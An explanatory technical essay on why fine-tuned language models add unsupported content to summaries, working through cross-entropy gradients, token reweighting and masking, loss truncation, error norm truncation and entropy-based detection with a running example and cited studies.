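# Reweighting the training loss against hallucinated tokens, and the limits of the method

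## How fine-tuning teaches a model to add unsupported content

A language model writes text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step, it gives every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. The program running the model picks one and adds it to the text, and the model predicts again. Developers first train a model on a very large body of general text, a stage called pretraining. Many then fine-tune it by training it further on a smaller set of examples of one task.

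A fine-tuning example for summarisation pairs a source with a reference. The source is the document that the summary should draw on, and the reference is a finished summary that the model learns to reproduce. For dialogue, the source is a passage of background knowledge and the reference is a reply. For image description, the source is a picture and the reference is a description of it.

An ideal reference would contain only what its source supports, but real ones often contain more. Here is an invented pair in the style of a news site:

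> Source: Firefighters pulled Martin Hale from the River Wear in Durham on Sunday morning after his canoe overturned. Mr Hale, a retired postman, had clung to a branch for an hour. He left hospital the same evening.
>
> Reference: Firefighters have rescued a 71-year-old man from a river in Durham after his canoe overturned.

The article does not give Mr Hale's age, but it supports everything else in the reference. "Rescued" rewords "pulled", and "a river in Durham" is a vaguer description of the Wear. Suppose the tokenizer splits "71-year-old" into three tokens, "71", "-year" and "-old". These are the only unsupported tokens in the example, and "71" causes nearly all the harm because the other two follow it almost automatically.

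To fine-tune on this pair, a developer needs a measure of how poorly the model predicts the reference. The standard one is the cross-entropy loss. The model takes in the article and then works through the reference position by position. At each position its input is the article plus the reference up to that point, and its output includes a probability for the token that actually comes next. The loss adds up the negative logarithms of those probabilities:

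L = − Σₜ log p(yₜ | x, y₁, …, yₜ₋₁)

Here x is the source, yₜ is the token at position t of the reference, and p is the model's probability for that token. A token that the model predicted with certainty adds nothing to the loss, and an improbable one adds a lot. If the model gives "Durham" a probability of 0.5 and "71" a probability of 0.02, "Durham" adds 0.69 and "71" adds 3.91 (using natural logarithms). Training adjusts the model's parameters in small steps to reduce the loss over all the examples.

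### Faithful, true, informative

Faithfulness is agreement between an output and its source, while factuality is truth about the world. An output can have either one without the other. If Mr Hale really is 71, the reference is true but unfaithful. If the article gives the wrong day for the rescue, a summary that repeats it is faithful but false.

Maynez, Narayan and colleagues (2020), in *On Faithfulness and Factuality in Abstractive Summarization*, give the example of a BBC article about Zac Goldsmith's selection as a candidate for mayor of London. The article does not mention the year of the election, but the reference summary and one model's summary both correctly put it in 2016. The model's summary also names the candidate as "Zac Goldwin", a Conservative MP who does not exist. Because one sentence can contain both correct and incorrect additions, *Hallucinated but Factual! Inspecting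 the Factuality of Hallucinations in Abstractive Summarization* (2021) evaluates hallucination and factuality separately for each named entity in a summary.

A summary can be faithful but of little use. "Firefighters rescued a man" contains no error, but it leaves out the river, the canoe and the town. Informativeness is how much of the source's relevant content an output conveys. Researchers often estimate it with ROUGE, a score for the overlap in wording between an output and the reference. Matching the reference raises the score even where the source doesn't support the reference, so a summary that happens to guess "71-year-old" scores higher than one that leaves the age out.

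Richness is the amount and variety of detail in an output, whether or not the source supports it. Mr Hale's age makes the reference richer without making it more informative about the article.

Abstractiveness is how far an output rewords its source instead of copying it. A summary that copies the article's first sentence has none but is certain to be faithful, so faithfulness scores alone are easy to game. Rewording gives a model more chances to make errors. In *FEQA*, Durmus and colleagues (2020) had people judge summaries from models trained on two news collections. Summaries that nearly copied the article were significantly more faithful than highly abstractive ones. The judges also agreed less often about the abstractive summaries, which suggests that errors there are harder to spot. *Evaluating the Tradeoff Between Abstractiveness and Factuality in Abstractive Summarization* (2021)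 reports human judgements of 10,200 summaries from a single model, BART, at varied degrees of abstractiveness, which separates the effect of rewording from differences between models.

### What annotators found in the references

XSum, the abstractive dataset in *FEQA*, pairs 226,711 BBC articles with one-sentence summaries. It is also where Maynez and colleagues counted unsupported content most carefully. They define a summary as hallucinated if it contains a span of one or more words that the input document does not support. Paraphrases do not count, and neither does anything a reader can infer from the document.

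Maynez and colleagues drew 500 articles at random from the XSum test set. For each article, three trained annotators marked the unsupported words in the reference summary and in summaries generated by four models. A summary counted as hallucinated only if all three annotators marked at least one of the same words. Even by that strict rule, 76.9% of the human-written references contained hallucinations.

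The annotators found extrinsic hallucination, which is material absent from the source, like Mr Hale's age, in 73.1% of the references. Only 7.4% had intrinsic hallucination, where the summary takes something from the source and misstates it or goes beyond it. The researchers' example is a reference that says "President Obama" when the article mentions Barack Obama and the office of president but never connects them.

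XSum's reference summaries can contain unsupported details because journalists wrote them as introductions to their own articles, and XSum treats each introduction as a summary of the text below it. A detail in the introduction, such as a person's age, may not appear in the rest of the article. The journalists did nothing wrong, and Maynez and colleagues presume that the references are true.

XSum is an extreme case, but other datasets also contain hallucinations. In *On the Origin of Hallucinations in Conversational Models*, Dziri, Milton and colleagues (2022) had people examine the standard datasets for training dialogue systems that reply from a given passage. More than 60% of the replies were hallucinated. Models trained on these datasets also hallucinated, and even amplified the problem.

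Models trained on cleaner references seem to produce cleaner output. *Annotating and Modeling Fine-grained Factuality in Summarization* (Goyal and Durrett, 2021) compared XSum with CNN/DailyMail, a news collection whose references stay much closer to the wording of the articles and are generally more reliable. Only 14% of sampled summaries from models trained on CNN/DailyMail contained errors, and most of those errors were garbled versions of something in the article. In 100 BART summaries from XSum, 60% of the errors were extrinsic. This is consistent with the idea that models learn from their references to add unsupported content, but it does not prove it, because the two collections also differ in abstractiveness, and a model that mostly copies will add little however reliable its references are.

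### Why cross-entropy copies the habit

The loss has no term for whether the source supports a token. The source is only an input the model may use for its prediction. "Durham" and "71" both count as correct because they are in the reference, so the model lowers its loss by making either one more probable. Maynez and colleagues note more generally that training for likelihood does not necessarily reward a model for being faithful.

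When a model is trained to produce "71", a number that is not in the article, it might memorise this particular pair, which does not help with new articles. It can also learn a pattern that carries over to them, that sentences about accidents tend to give an age just before "man" or "woman".

The training loss is lowest when a model adds unsupported details as often as the references do. Suppose that none of 100 training articles about accidents gives an age, but 60 of their references include one. If the model gives probability q to an age at that position, its average loss there, ignoring which age it is, is −[0.6 log q + 0.4 log(1 − q)]. This is smallest at q = 0.6, where the loss is 0.67. A more careful model, which gives an unsupported age a probability of only 0.05, has an average loss of 1.82. Training therefore pushes that model's probability of adding an age up towards 0.6.

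The fine-tuned model may include unsupported content even more often than its training data does. If it always outputs the most probable continuation, and it gives a probability of 0.6 to stating an age, it will state an age in every such summary. This is one possible cause of the amplification that Dziri and colleagues observed.

The journalist who wrote "71-year-old" presumably knew Mr Hale's age. A model given a new article about a new accident has learned to include an age but doesn't know the right one, so it adds a plausible number. In the XSum annotations, the best of the four models, which started from the pretrained model BERT, hallucinated in 73.1% of its summaries. The annotators then checked the hallucinated summaries against Wikipedia and Google Search. Those that all three annotators found to be true made up only 7.8% of the model's output, or about one in nine of its hallucinated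 summaries.

Faulty references do not explain all of the models' hallucinations. Across the four models, 63.3% to 71.5% of summaries had an extrinsic hallucination, slightly below the rate in the references. But 16.9% to 19.9% had an intrinsic hallucination, more than twice the 7.4% in the references. Maynez and colleagues attribute this to the models' weak grasp of the document as a whole. Changing how training treats faulty references should therefore reduce extrinsic hallucinations, such as invented ages, more than intrinsic ones, which misread the document.

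### How often current models do it

All of those summarisers are old and small by present standards, but newer models also add unsupported content. Vectara, a company that sells software for detecting hallucinations, keeps a public leaderboard of how often models do this. It asks each model to summarise more than 7,700 articles, some as long as 32,000 tokens, using only the information in each article. Vectara's detector then scores each summary between 0 and 1, and a summary that scores below 0.5 counts as hallucinated. Refusals to summarise do not count towards the hallucination rate. *GauntletScore* (Hobbs and Hinson, 2026) reports that on 22 October 2026 the latest models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI hallucinated in between 6.5% and 19.2% of their summaries.

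Newer models do not reliably do better. Hobbs and Hinson note that GPT-4.1, which OpenAI released in April 2025, has a rate of 5.6%, lower than all four of the newest models. Google's Gemini 4 Argon has a rate of 12.1%, compared with 7.0% for the older Gemini 2.5 Pro.

The leaderboard figures depend on a detector's judgement, and they are rates per summary, so a long summary with one bad sentence counts the same as one that is entirely invented. They also count additions and contradictions together. Xu, Iqbal and Montgomery (2026) separated the two in *Measuring Google AI Overviews*, a study of the answers that Google displays above its search results. A language model split the answers into 98,020 claims and compared each claim with the pages that Google cited for it. The cited pages failed to support 11.0% of all claims, including 7.0% that they did not address and 2.7% that they contradicted.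 Some of the 7.0% may be claims supported by text that the researchers' software could not retrieve, such as the paywalled part of an article. Even so, the most common fault in this deployed system was an unsupported addition, like Mr Hale's age.

The figures show that explicitly telling a model to stick to the source is not enough to prevent unsupported content. But none of this evidence shows that bad references cause the problem in current models, which go through several kinds of training.

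### Counting some tokens less

Cross-entropy weights every token of the reference equally, but a developer can keep the training examples and make unsupported tokens count for less in the loss than supported ones. In the running example, "Durham" and "canoe" would keep their full weight, while "71" would count for less or nothing. Goyal and Durrett apply a version of this to summarisation, using a second model to locate erroneous spans in the references and a modified training objective that accounts for them.

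The first difficulty is finding the unsupported tokens. Maynez and colleagues used three trained annotators for each of 500 references, but the full XSum training set has 204,045, so the labelling has to be automatic. The method must tell an addition like "71" from a legitimate rewording like "rescued". Some cases are less clear. If the reference had called Mr Hale "elderly", it is debatable whether the words "retired postman" would support that.

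Giving unsupported tokens less weight in training may also remove useful content from summaries. A model that no longer learns from unsupported ages might stop mentioning ages even when the article gives them, or it might produce only safe, general summaries such as "Firefighters rescued a man". Maynez and colleagues report no consensus on whether a summary must keep strictly to its document, but they accept a hallucination if it improves the summary and is true given the document and background knowledge. On that view, a correct "2016" in the story about the London election helps the reader, and a method that reduces its weight because the article doesn't mention it removes useful information.

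## What a token weight does to learning

Suppose a developer has some method that marks "71", "-year" and "-old" as unsupported. The simplest way to use those marks is to multiply the loss at each position by a number, the token weight w:

L = − Σₜ wₜ log p(yₜ | x, y₁, …, yₜ₋₁)

When every weight is 1, the loss is ordinary cross-entropy. A weight of 0.5 halves a token's contribution, and a weight of 0 removes it, which researchers call masking.

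The effect on learning depends on the gradient, the direction and size of the change that each token calls for. At every position the model computes a score, or logit, for each token in its vocabulary. The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing by the total:

p(v) = exp(z_v) / Σᵤ exp(z_u)

If the reference token is y, the weighted loss at that position is therefore w(−z_y + log Σᵤ exp(z_u)). Differentiating with respect to z_y gives −1 from the first term and exp(z_y) / Σᵤ exp(z_u), which is p(y), from the second. Writing p for p(y):

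∂L/∂z_y = w(p − 1)

For any other token v, the derivative is w·p(v). Training moves against the gradient, so it raises the reference token's logit in proportion to w(1 − p) and lowers each other token's logit in proportion to w·p(v).

With a weight of 1, a reference token that the model gave a probability of 0.6 has a gradient of −0.40. One with a probability of 0.02, like "71", has a gradient of −0.98, about two and a half times as large. Unsupported tokens are often hard to predict because the source contains no clue to them, so ordinary training often produces the largest gradients on the tokens a developer least wants the model to learn. A weight of about 0.41 would reduce the gradient for "71" to −0.40. The weights on "-year" and "-old" have little effect, because 1 − p is close to zero for both once the model has read "71".

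The strong pull on improbable tokens is also how fine-tuning teaches anything new. Li, He and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Token Reweighting for SFT*, point out that a low probability can mean that the reference contains useful information the model lacked, or that the reference is wrong and the model was right to prefer something else. The gradient is the same in both cases. They also note that a non-negative weight can shrink the upward push on a reference token but never reverse it, so directly lowering the probability of "71" at that position takes a negative signal of some kind. Training on other tokens can still move that probability in either direction, because all positions share the model's parameters.

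### From weights to probabilities

A gradient describes one step. To see where many steps lead, take 100 articles about canoeing accidents whose references all reach the words "after his canoe overturned". In 70 of them the sentence stops there. The other 30 add a detail that the article does not support, such as "in high winds". Let q be the model's probability of adding a detail, and give the first token of the addition a weight w while the full stop keeps a weight of 1. Treating the 100 positions as alike, the average loss is:

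−[0.3w log q + 0.7 log(1 − q)]

Setting the derivative to zero gives 0.3w/q = 0.7/(1 − q), and so:

q = 0.3w / (0.3w + 0.7)

At w = 1 the model adds a detail with probability 0.30, the same rate as in the references. At w = 0.5 the probability is about 0.18, and at w = 0.1 it is about 0.04. The weight multiplies the odds of adding a detail, so 3 to 7 becomes 3w to 7.

The same weight does less where more of the references have the fault:

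| References that add a detail | w = 1 | w = 0.5 | w = 0.1 | w = 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 0.30 | 0.18 | 0.04 | 0 |
| 60% | 0.60 | 0.43 | 0.13 | 0 |
| 95% | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.66 | 0 |
| 100% | 1 | 1 | 1 | undefined |

If the program always picks the most probable token, the model in the 60% row adds a detail every time at w = 1 and never at w = 0.5, because the probability of a detail is then 0.43, below one half. A modest weight can therefore change the output completely in one place and not at all in another.

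Labelling mistakes also limit the effect. If the labelling method misses 6 of the 30 additions, those 6 keep their full weight, and masking the other 24 still leaves a probability of 0.06/0.76, or about 0.08.

The calculation assumes that the model meets the same context many times with different continuations. Thrampoulidis (2024), in *Implicit Optimization Bias of Next-token Prediction in Linear Models*, treats this as normal in language modelling. For example, "She is excellent at her role as a" might be followed by "doctor" in one training text and "lawyer" in another. The training loss then reaches its lower bound only if the model's probability for each next token equals that token's frequency after the context. Weighting the tokens replaces these frequencies with weighted ones. In fine-tuning for summarisation, however, every context includes a different article, so the 100 positions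 act as a repeated context only to the extent that the model treats them alike. This difference matters when training runs for a long time.

### Two limits of masking

The bottom row of the table has an undefined entry. When every reference adds an unsupported detail at a given position, the formula becomes w/(w + 0), which is 1 for any positive weight, however small. At w = 0 it is 0/0, because every loss term at that position disappears and all values of q give the same loss.

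Masking removes the bad example without supplying a good one. Suppose every reference in a collection gives an age after "rescued a", and a developer masks all the ages. The model is still trained to predict "man", but only after an age, so no reference shows it that "man" can come directly after "a". The fine-tuned model's prediction after "rescued a" then depends on its behavior before fine-tuning and any indirect effects of training on other positions. A model trained on a lot of news may well predict an age anyway. Few collections are this uniform, but the closer a collection comes to it, the fewer of its references show the model the alternative.

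*Teaching Models to Understand (but not Generate) High-risk Data* (Wang, Finlayson and colleagues, 2025) describes an experiment with masking where the model had alternatives to the masked tokens. A small model, OLMo 1B, was fine-tuned on answers to questions about invented authors, with the authors' names masked. When asked the questions, it gave a name in 4.1% of its outputs, compared with 34.3% for a model trained on every token. It used "he" or "she" instead, or left the subject out. Pronouns are an easy substitute for names, and the model had presumably learned to use them long before this training. An invented age can also be left out, but only if the model has learned that a sentence can go on without one.

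Even here, masking reduced the share of answers that a language model judged fully correct, from 28.2% with ordinary training to 20.8%. The masked names were not errors, so the comparison provides little evidence about masking hallucinations, but it shows that withholding some targets can reduce what a model learns from the rest.

The other limit is that masking an unsupported token doesn't stop the model from starting the phrase that leads to it. Suppose the reference had read "a man aged 71" and the developer masked only "71", because the article doesn't support the number. The word "aged" keeps its full weight. If 60% of references have "aged" at this point, the model learns to write it with a probability of 0.6, just as it would without the mask. Almost the only sensible continuation is then a number. Training has given the model no number to copy, so it guesses. The same mask works much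 better in "a 71-year-old man", because the number begins the phrase about age.

Hans, Wen and colleagues (2024), in *Be like a Goldfish, Don't Memorize! Mitigating Memorization in Generative LLMs*, produced such guesses on purpose. To stop models from reciting their training text, they left a fraction of tokens out of the loss, chosen without regard to meaning. In one experiment, the training data repeated 2,000 Wikipedia passages 50 times each, with every third token masked. When the model tried to continue a passage, its first departure from the original was at a masked token in 94.1% of cases. The model still generated a token there, but a different one from the original. That is useful for preventing copyright infringement, but it is the opposite of what a developer wants when trying to stop a model from inventing someone's age.

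A mask therefore needs to cover the token that commits the sentence to the unsupported detail. Goyal and Durrett's rule tends to do this. Their detector judges grammatical links between pairs of words, and they mask every word in an unsupported link. If the detector rejected the links from "man" to "aged" and from "aged" to "71", all three words would drop out of the loss. The mask would then cover "aged", which opens the unsupported detail, but training would also skip "man", which is supported.

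### Masked tokens remain in view

Masking removes a token from the training targets but leaves it in the text the model reads. Goyal and Durrett's objective multiplies each word's log probability by 1 or 0, but that probability still depends on the article and on all the earlier words of the summary, including the masked ones. For example, if "71-year-old" is masked, the model's input still ends with "a 71-year-old" when it learns to predict "man".

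A model can learn a good deal from text it is never trained to predict. In another experiment, Wang and colleagues continued the pretraining of OLMo 1B on data that included toxic Reddit posts, with the toxic sentences masked. A simple classifier recognised toxic comments from this model's internal activations better than from those of a model trained on the same posts without masking. *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms* (2026) applies the same kind of mask to an invented marker token, which the model reads throughout a training corpus but never has to predict. The model learns to condition on the marker instead of writing it. An otherwise identical model trained without the mask behaved markedly less safely after fine-tuning on risky advice, although the mechanism remains unclear.

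This has a mixed effect on hallucination. Because "71-year-old" stays in the context, the rest of the reference remains grammatical and the model can learn from it normally. But later tokens may depend on the masked ones. If the reference had gone on to call Mr Hale "the pensioner", a model could learn to predict "pensioner" partly from "71". Given a new article, the model would have no such number in its context unless it had invented one, in which case what it had learned would help it build a consistent story around the invented number.

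### What to divide by

Training software usually reports an average loss instead of a sum. When some tokens have a weight of zero, the developer can divide by the total number of tokens or by the number with nonzero weight. Suppose the tokenizer turns the reference about Mr Hale into 20 tokens, including punctuation and the end-of-text marker, and the developer masks the three that make up "71-year-old". Dividing the remaining loss by 20 leaves each unmasked token's contribution unchanged, while dividing by 17 multiplies it by 20/17, an increase of about 18%.

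A software default often determines the choice. PyTorch's standard function for this loss, *CrossEntropyLoss*, lets a developer flag targets to ignore and by default averages the loss over the remaining targets. If the developer instead computes each token's loss separately, multiplies it by 0 or 1 and averages over all positions, the divisor still includes the ignored tokens.

The difference is small for a lightly masked summary but grows quickly as more tokens are masked. *Not All Tokens Learn Alike* (2026), a study of reinforcement learning for reasoning, keeps only 20% of the tokens in each response. Dividing the loss by the number kept makes the effective updates about five times as large as dividing by the full length. The study runs both versions because an apparent benefit of the chosen tokens might otherwise come from bigger updates. Comparing a masked summariser with an unmasked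 one at a single learning rate raises the same problem. *Token Weighting for Long-Range Language Modeling* (2025) avoids it for fractional weights by rescaling them to add up to the number of tokens, so the learning rate can stay the same.

The effect of a token weight also depends on whether the software averages the loss over one reference or a whole batch. Hans and colleagues define their loss for a single sequence and divide by the number of tokens kept in it. If half the tokens in a reference are unsupported and therefore dropped, each remaining token counts double, so the references with the largest share of unsupported tokens have the most influence per remaining token. Averaging over a batch spreads this increase over all its examples, but the weight then varies between batches. *Rethinking Length-Based Training* (2026) shows for speech models that a batch with fewer valid targets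 gives each one a larger coefficient. Dividing by a fixed number removes both effects.

None of these figures translates directly into how far the parameters move, because most language models are trained with Adam or its variant AdamW, which scale each update using a running record of recent gradients. This scaling mostly cancels out a constant 18% increase in the whole loss, but not changes from batch to batch.

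### When the weights stop mattering

The frequency example describes where the weighted loss is lowest, but for some models that point does not depend on the weights. In *What is the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning?*, Byrd and Lipton (2018) trained image classifiers to tell cats from dogs, with 5,000 pictures of each, and made errors on one class count up to 256 times as much as errors on the other. Early in training, the weights strongly affected how many new pictures a network classified as dogs. After enough passes through the data, the weighted networks were indistinguishable from unweighted ones for most of the ratios Byrd and Lipton tried.

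The gradient formula gives the intuition. These networks are large enough to classify every training picture correctly. They can then keep lowering the loss by growing more confident about all the pictures at once, without having to misclassify cats to get more dogs right. As p approaches 1 for every example, w(p − 1) approaches zero whether w is 1 or 1/256, only more slowly with the smaller weight.

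The influence of the weights also faded in text classification, when Byrd and Lipton fine-tuned BERT to judge whether two sentences were paraphrases. The most heavily weighted models took more than 100 passes through the data to settle, whereas developers usually fine-tune BERT on this sort of task for three or four. In the image experiments, an L2 penalty, which discourages large parameters, preserved some of the weights' influence, but dropout, which switches off random parts of the network during training, did not. Removing some of the training pictures of one class, instead of reducing their weight, had a clear and lasting effect.

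*Understanding the role of importance weighting for deep learning* (Xu, Ye and Ruan, 2021) gives conditions under which this should happen. The model must be able to separate the training data, meaning it can give every example's correct label the highest score. The loss must fall off exponentially as the model grows more confident, which cross-entropy does. Every weight must lie between two positive bounds, which excludes a weight of zero. The proofs also place restrictions on the network that an ordinary language model does not meet. For linear models, the influence of the weights shrinks very slowly, with the logarithm of the number of training steps. If a linear model cannot separate part of the data, the weights still determine the solution on that part.

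Whether text generation meets these conditions depends on what counts as a repeated context. If the same context recurs with different continuations, no model can give all of them the highest score. The data are then not separable, and training converges to the weighted frequencies in the table. But a summarisation model is given a different article for each reference. Only one training example contains the article about Mr Hale, and in it "71" always follows "rescued a". A large enough model could memorise that. Giving "71" a weight of 0.1 instead of 1 would delay the memorisation but not prevent it.

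*Data Repetition Beats Data Scaling in Long-CoT Supervised Fine-Tuning*, by Kopiczko, Vaze and colleagues (2026), gives an idea of how soon separation would happen. The researchers fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter model, Olmo3-7B, on worked solutions to problems and measured how often its top prediction matched the next token of its training text. In one set of runs, they kept the number of updates fixed, so more passes meant fewer examples. The match rate was 75.7% after one pass, 92.2% after eight, 98.0% after 16 and 100% after 32, which is separation in the sense the theory requires. A journalist's choice of detail is probably harder to predict than the next step of a solution, so summaries might take more passes.

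A developer who fine-tunes for a few passes is therefore still in the period when weights have an effect, and that effect can be large. Zhao and Thrampoulidis (2026), in *Why Loss Re-weighting Works If You Stop Early*, trained a small network on handwritten digits, with ten times as many examples of two digits as of two others. With equal weights, the network began to tell the two rare digits apart only at step 183, whereas with extra weight on the rare digits it had made balanced progress on all four by step 70. In their simplified mathematical model of such training, both weightings eventually reach the same solution.

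Long training is also a practical concern. Kopiczko and colleagues recommend many passes over a small dataset, because their models kept getting better at reasoning until they had nearly memorised it. Anyone who does this with fractional weights on unsupported tokens could expect the weights to lose much of their effect. Masking is safer in this respect. A token with a weight of zero contributes nothing to the loss on any pass, so it is more like the pictures Byrd and Lipton removed than the ones they down-weighted.

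Even in short runs, behaviour may not change smoothly with weight as it does in the frequency example. *From Reweighting to Rewriting* (2026) reports an attempt to change how often four language models decline to answer by raising or lowering the weight of the training examples with the greatest estimated influence on that behaviour. Changing the strength of the weights had no consistent effect, and rewriting the same examples worked better. The experiment weighted whole examples and chose them using an estimate that may be poor, so it is weak evidence about weighting single tokens that a detector has marked as unsupported.

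## Weights taken from the model's own loss or uncertainty

The loss that fine-tuning already computes for each token might show which tokens are unsupported. In the running example, "71" had a much higher loss than "Durham". If unsupported tokens generally have higher loss, a developer can find them without annotators or a second model.

### Dropping the references with the highest loss

In *Improved Natural Language Generation via Loss Truncation*, Kang and Hashimoto (2020) tried this on Gigaword, a large collection of news text paired with headlines. They read 300 headlines and found that 35% contained unsupported facts, meaning facts missing from the text. For example, one headline said that Microsoft released an upgrade on Thursday, but the text doesn't mention a day. A standard model had an average loss of 34.3 on the headlines with unsupported facts and 20.5 on the rest. More than 80%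 of the headlines with a loss above 40 contained unsupported facts. Each loss is summed over all the tokens in a headline, so part of the gap may come from differences in length.

Loss truncation begins with ordinary training on every example. An untrained model has a high loss on everything, so its losses don't show which references are bad. This stage also lets the model learn grammar and phrasing from references that it will later skip. After that, the program records the losses on the last 10,000 examples. To drop a fraction c of the data, it sets a cut-off that separates the highest fraction c of those losses from the rest, and it sets the loss to zero for any example above the cut-off. It updates the cut-off every 10,000 examples, so training may skip a reference on one pass and use it on the next.

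Every token in a skipped reference has a weight of 0, so if "71" pushes the reference about Mr Hale over the cut-off, the model also learns nothing from "rescued" or "canoe".

### What the theory guarantees

Kang and Hashimoto argue for truncation because −log p has no upper limit. A model that gives a probability of zero to a single reference has an infinite average loss, however well it predicts the others. To keep the loss finite, a model must give some probability to even the worst references. They illustrate this by fitting one bell curve to a main cluster of points around zero and a smaller cluster of invalid points to the right. The curve with the lowest log loss peaks at about 3, between the clusters, where there is hardly any data.

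They would prefer to minimise total variation distance (TV), which measures how easily a judge could tell the model's outputs from the references. The judge sees one text, equally likely to be an output or a reference, and guesses which it is. TV is 1 minus twice the error rate of the best possible judge, so it is 0 if the judge can only guess and 1 if the judge is always right. A few bad references can change TV only slightly, but TV is hard to optimise directly.

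Log loss provides an indirect route. The Kullback–Leibler divergence (KL) from the references to the model is the average log loss minus a constant that the model cannot change, and a standard result called Pinsker's inequality states that TV² ≤ ½KL. Kang and Hashimoto prove a version for training data with a fraction c removed:

TV² ≤ ½KL(remaining data) + 2c + c²

Suppose a model matches 90% of the references perfectly and gives the other 10% zero probability. The total variation distance is then 0.1. Pinsker's inequality gives an infinite upper bound on this distance, while the new inequality gives √0.21, or about 0.46.

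The bound is informative only if c is below about 0.41. TV cannot exceed 1, and above that threshold the terms 2c + c² already add up to more than 1. In the Gigaword experiments c was 0.6, which brings those terms to 1.56, so the theorem guarantees nothing about the models that Kang and Hashimoto tested.

TV also measures how closely a model matches the references, including their faults. A model with a TV of zero on Gigaword would add new facts to about 35% of its headlines. Truncation can improve faithfulness only if most of the examples it drops are unfaithful, and the theorem does not address whether they are.

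### The headline experiment

Kang and Hashimoto trained an LSTM, a type of network common before the transformer, to write headlines with and without truncation. They scored the headlines with HUSE, which combines human ratings with the model's probabilities to estimate how hard it is to tell the headlines from real ones. When they sampled directly from each model, truncation raised HUSE from 0.55 to 0.58. The quality component rose from 0.58 to 0.70, while diversity fell from 0.98 to 0.88.

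Crowd workers also rated how much of the information in each headline was in the article. Headlines from the truncated model averaged 3.79, compared with 3.63 for the human-written ones and 3.51 for the ordinary model with beam search, a procedure that looks for a high-probability output. But the truncated model's score depended on a second filter, in which the program sampled many headlines and chose one at random from the 10% with the lowest loss. There is no such rating for truncation alone, or for the ordinary model with the same filter, so the experiment does not show how much of the improvement came from truncation. With the filter, diversity fell to 0.12.

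### From whole references to single tokens

Goyal, Xu and colleagues (2021), in *Training Dynamics for Text Summarization Models*, studied when a summariser learns to add unsupported content. They saved copies of BART and a similar model, PEGASUS, at ten points during fine-tuning and had each copy summarise 800 articles. On XSum, BART's summaries were about as abstractive as the references after 10% of the training, but factual errors, as measured by Goyal and Durrett's detector, kept increasing after that. Throughout training, the models also tended to give unsupported words in the references a lower probability than supported ones. For example, in a reference about a suspect package at a political party's office, BART soon gave "package" a high probability and only later learned "Party", which the article does not support.

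One approach is to let the model train normally for a while and then drop the tokens it still predicts badly. Goyal and colleagues fine-tuned BART on XSum for 10,000 steps and, for the second half, dropped every token whose loss was above the median for recent tokens. The resulting model produced a smaller share of summaries with errors than ordinary BART. Dropping whole summaries at the same percentile brought no improvement. Goyal and colleagues suggest that a typical faulty summary has three or four wrong words out of 20, so an average over the whole summary hides them. The result relies on an automatic error detector, and no human judgements confirm it.

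Goyal and colleagues found that dropping high-loss tokens on XSum left abstractiveness and ROUGE roughly unchanged. This token-level truncation might be expected to make summaries less abstractive, because copied words are usually the easiest to predict. One possible reason it didn't is that BART had already reached the references' level of abstractiveness long before the dropping began. On CNN/DailyMail, they made summaries much more abstractive by dropping the low-loss tokens instead, since those are often copied words.

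In one training example, the article is about a rugby player called Lam. The reference describes him as "Bristol flanker Jack Lam", with a two-year contract at "the Championship club until 2018". The article doesn't mention his first name, his position, the division or the end date. After the warm-up, the method dropped "Jack", "Championship", "until" and "2018". It also dropped "flank" but kept the ending "-er". Keeping "-er" does little harm, because it follows "flank" almost automatically, as "-old" follows "71-year".

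The method also mistakenly dropped "Bristol" at one of the three later checkpoints and "club" at another, although the article mentions both. Half of all tokens are above the cut-off, so many supported words must be among them.

### Using the rest of the distribution

Different predictions can produce the same high loss on a token. Suppose the model gives "71" a probability of 0.02 after "Firefighters have rescued a". It may have spread the remaining probability evenly over 49 other ages, or it may have given 0.95 to "man".

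Li, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *Error Norm Truncation*, separate these cases with a measure that uses the probability of every token v in the vocabulary. For a reference token y, it is:

error norm = √[(1 − p(y))² + Σ p(v)²], summing over all v other than y

If the model spreads its probability over 50 ages, the error norm for "71" is 0.99. If it gives 0.95 to "man" but the training text has a different word, the error norm is 1.36, close to the maximum of √2, or about 1.41. Error Norm Truncation drops tokens whose error norm is above a cut-off, so it removes tokens that conflict with a confident prediction and keeps those where many continuations are plausible.

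The method is meant to keep legitimate rewordings. If the reference has "house" and the model has divided its probability among "building", "hotel" and "mansion", the low probability of "house" does not indicate an error. But the method would also keep an invented age, such as "71", once the model has learned to predict that an age comes next, but not which age. "71" is then one of many plausible numbers and has a low error norm.

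Li and colleagues marked the exact unsupported tokens in Kang and Hashimoto's 300 headlines and scored every token with a pretrained BART model. Supported and unsupported tokens overlapped less in error norm than in loss. This is encouraging, but they did not measure faithfulness in their training experiments. On CNN/DailyMail, the method raised the ROUGE-1 score of T5-small, a small pretrained model, from 42.19 to 42.63. BART-base scored 43.48 with the method and 43.50 with ordinary training.

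The largest gains came in translation, with deliberately damaged data. Li and colleagues added training pairs whose "translation" was the untranslated source sentence. When they added half as many bad pairs as good ones, ordinary training scored 28.6 on BLEU, a measure of overlap with a reference translation. Loss truncation scored 29.4 and Error Norm Truncation 32.4. When they added only 10% as many, ordinary training did best, at 34.9 against 33.3 for Error Norm Truncation. An untranslated sentence is also a much cruder error than a made-up age in a fluent summary.

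### Weighting examples by a pretrained model's uncertainty

The truncation methods use the losses of the model in training, which change as it learns the bad references. Cha and Lee (2024), in *Pre-trained Language Models Return Distinguishable Probability Distributions to Unfaithfully Hallucinated Texts*, instead score the training data with a pretrained model before any fine-tuning. They calculate two averages over the tokens of each text. One is the log probability of the tokens. The other is the entropy of the model's predictions:

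H = −Σ p(v) log p(v), summing over every token v in the vocabulary

Entropy is zero when the model is certain of the next token and high when it spreads probability over many tokens. Unlike the loss at a position, entropy does not depend on which token the text has there.

Cha and Lee compared faithful and hallucinated texts using 24 models and six datasets of dialogue, summaries and biographies. The two groups' distributions differed significantly in 88% to 98% of cases, depending on model type and measure. Hallucinated texts usually had higher entropy and lower probability, though BART did not follow the pattern for probability.

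Most of the datasets had thousands of labelled texts, so even small differences could be statistically significant. The Kolmogorov–Smirnov statistic, which is the largest gap between the two groups' cumulative distributions, averaged between 0.27 and 0.39. At 0.39, the best single cut-off might flag 65% of the hallucinated texts along with 26% of the faithful ones. The two groups were hardest to separate on XSum.

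Bigger models were not reliably better at this, and the larger versions of T5 were much worse than the smallest. As Cha and Lee fine-tuned GPT-2 on dialogue, the groups moved further apart in log probability but closer together in entropy, so a developer who wants to use entropy should measure it before fine-tuning.

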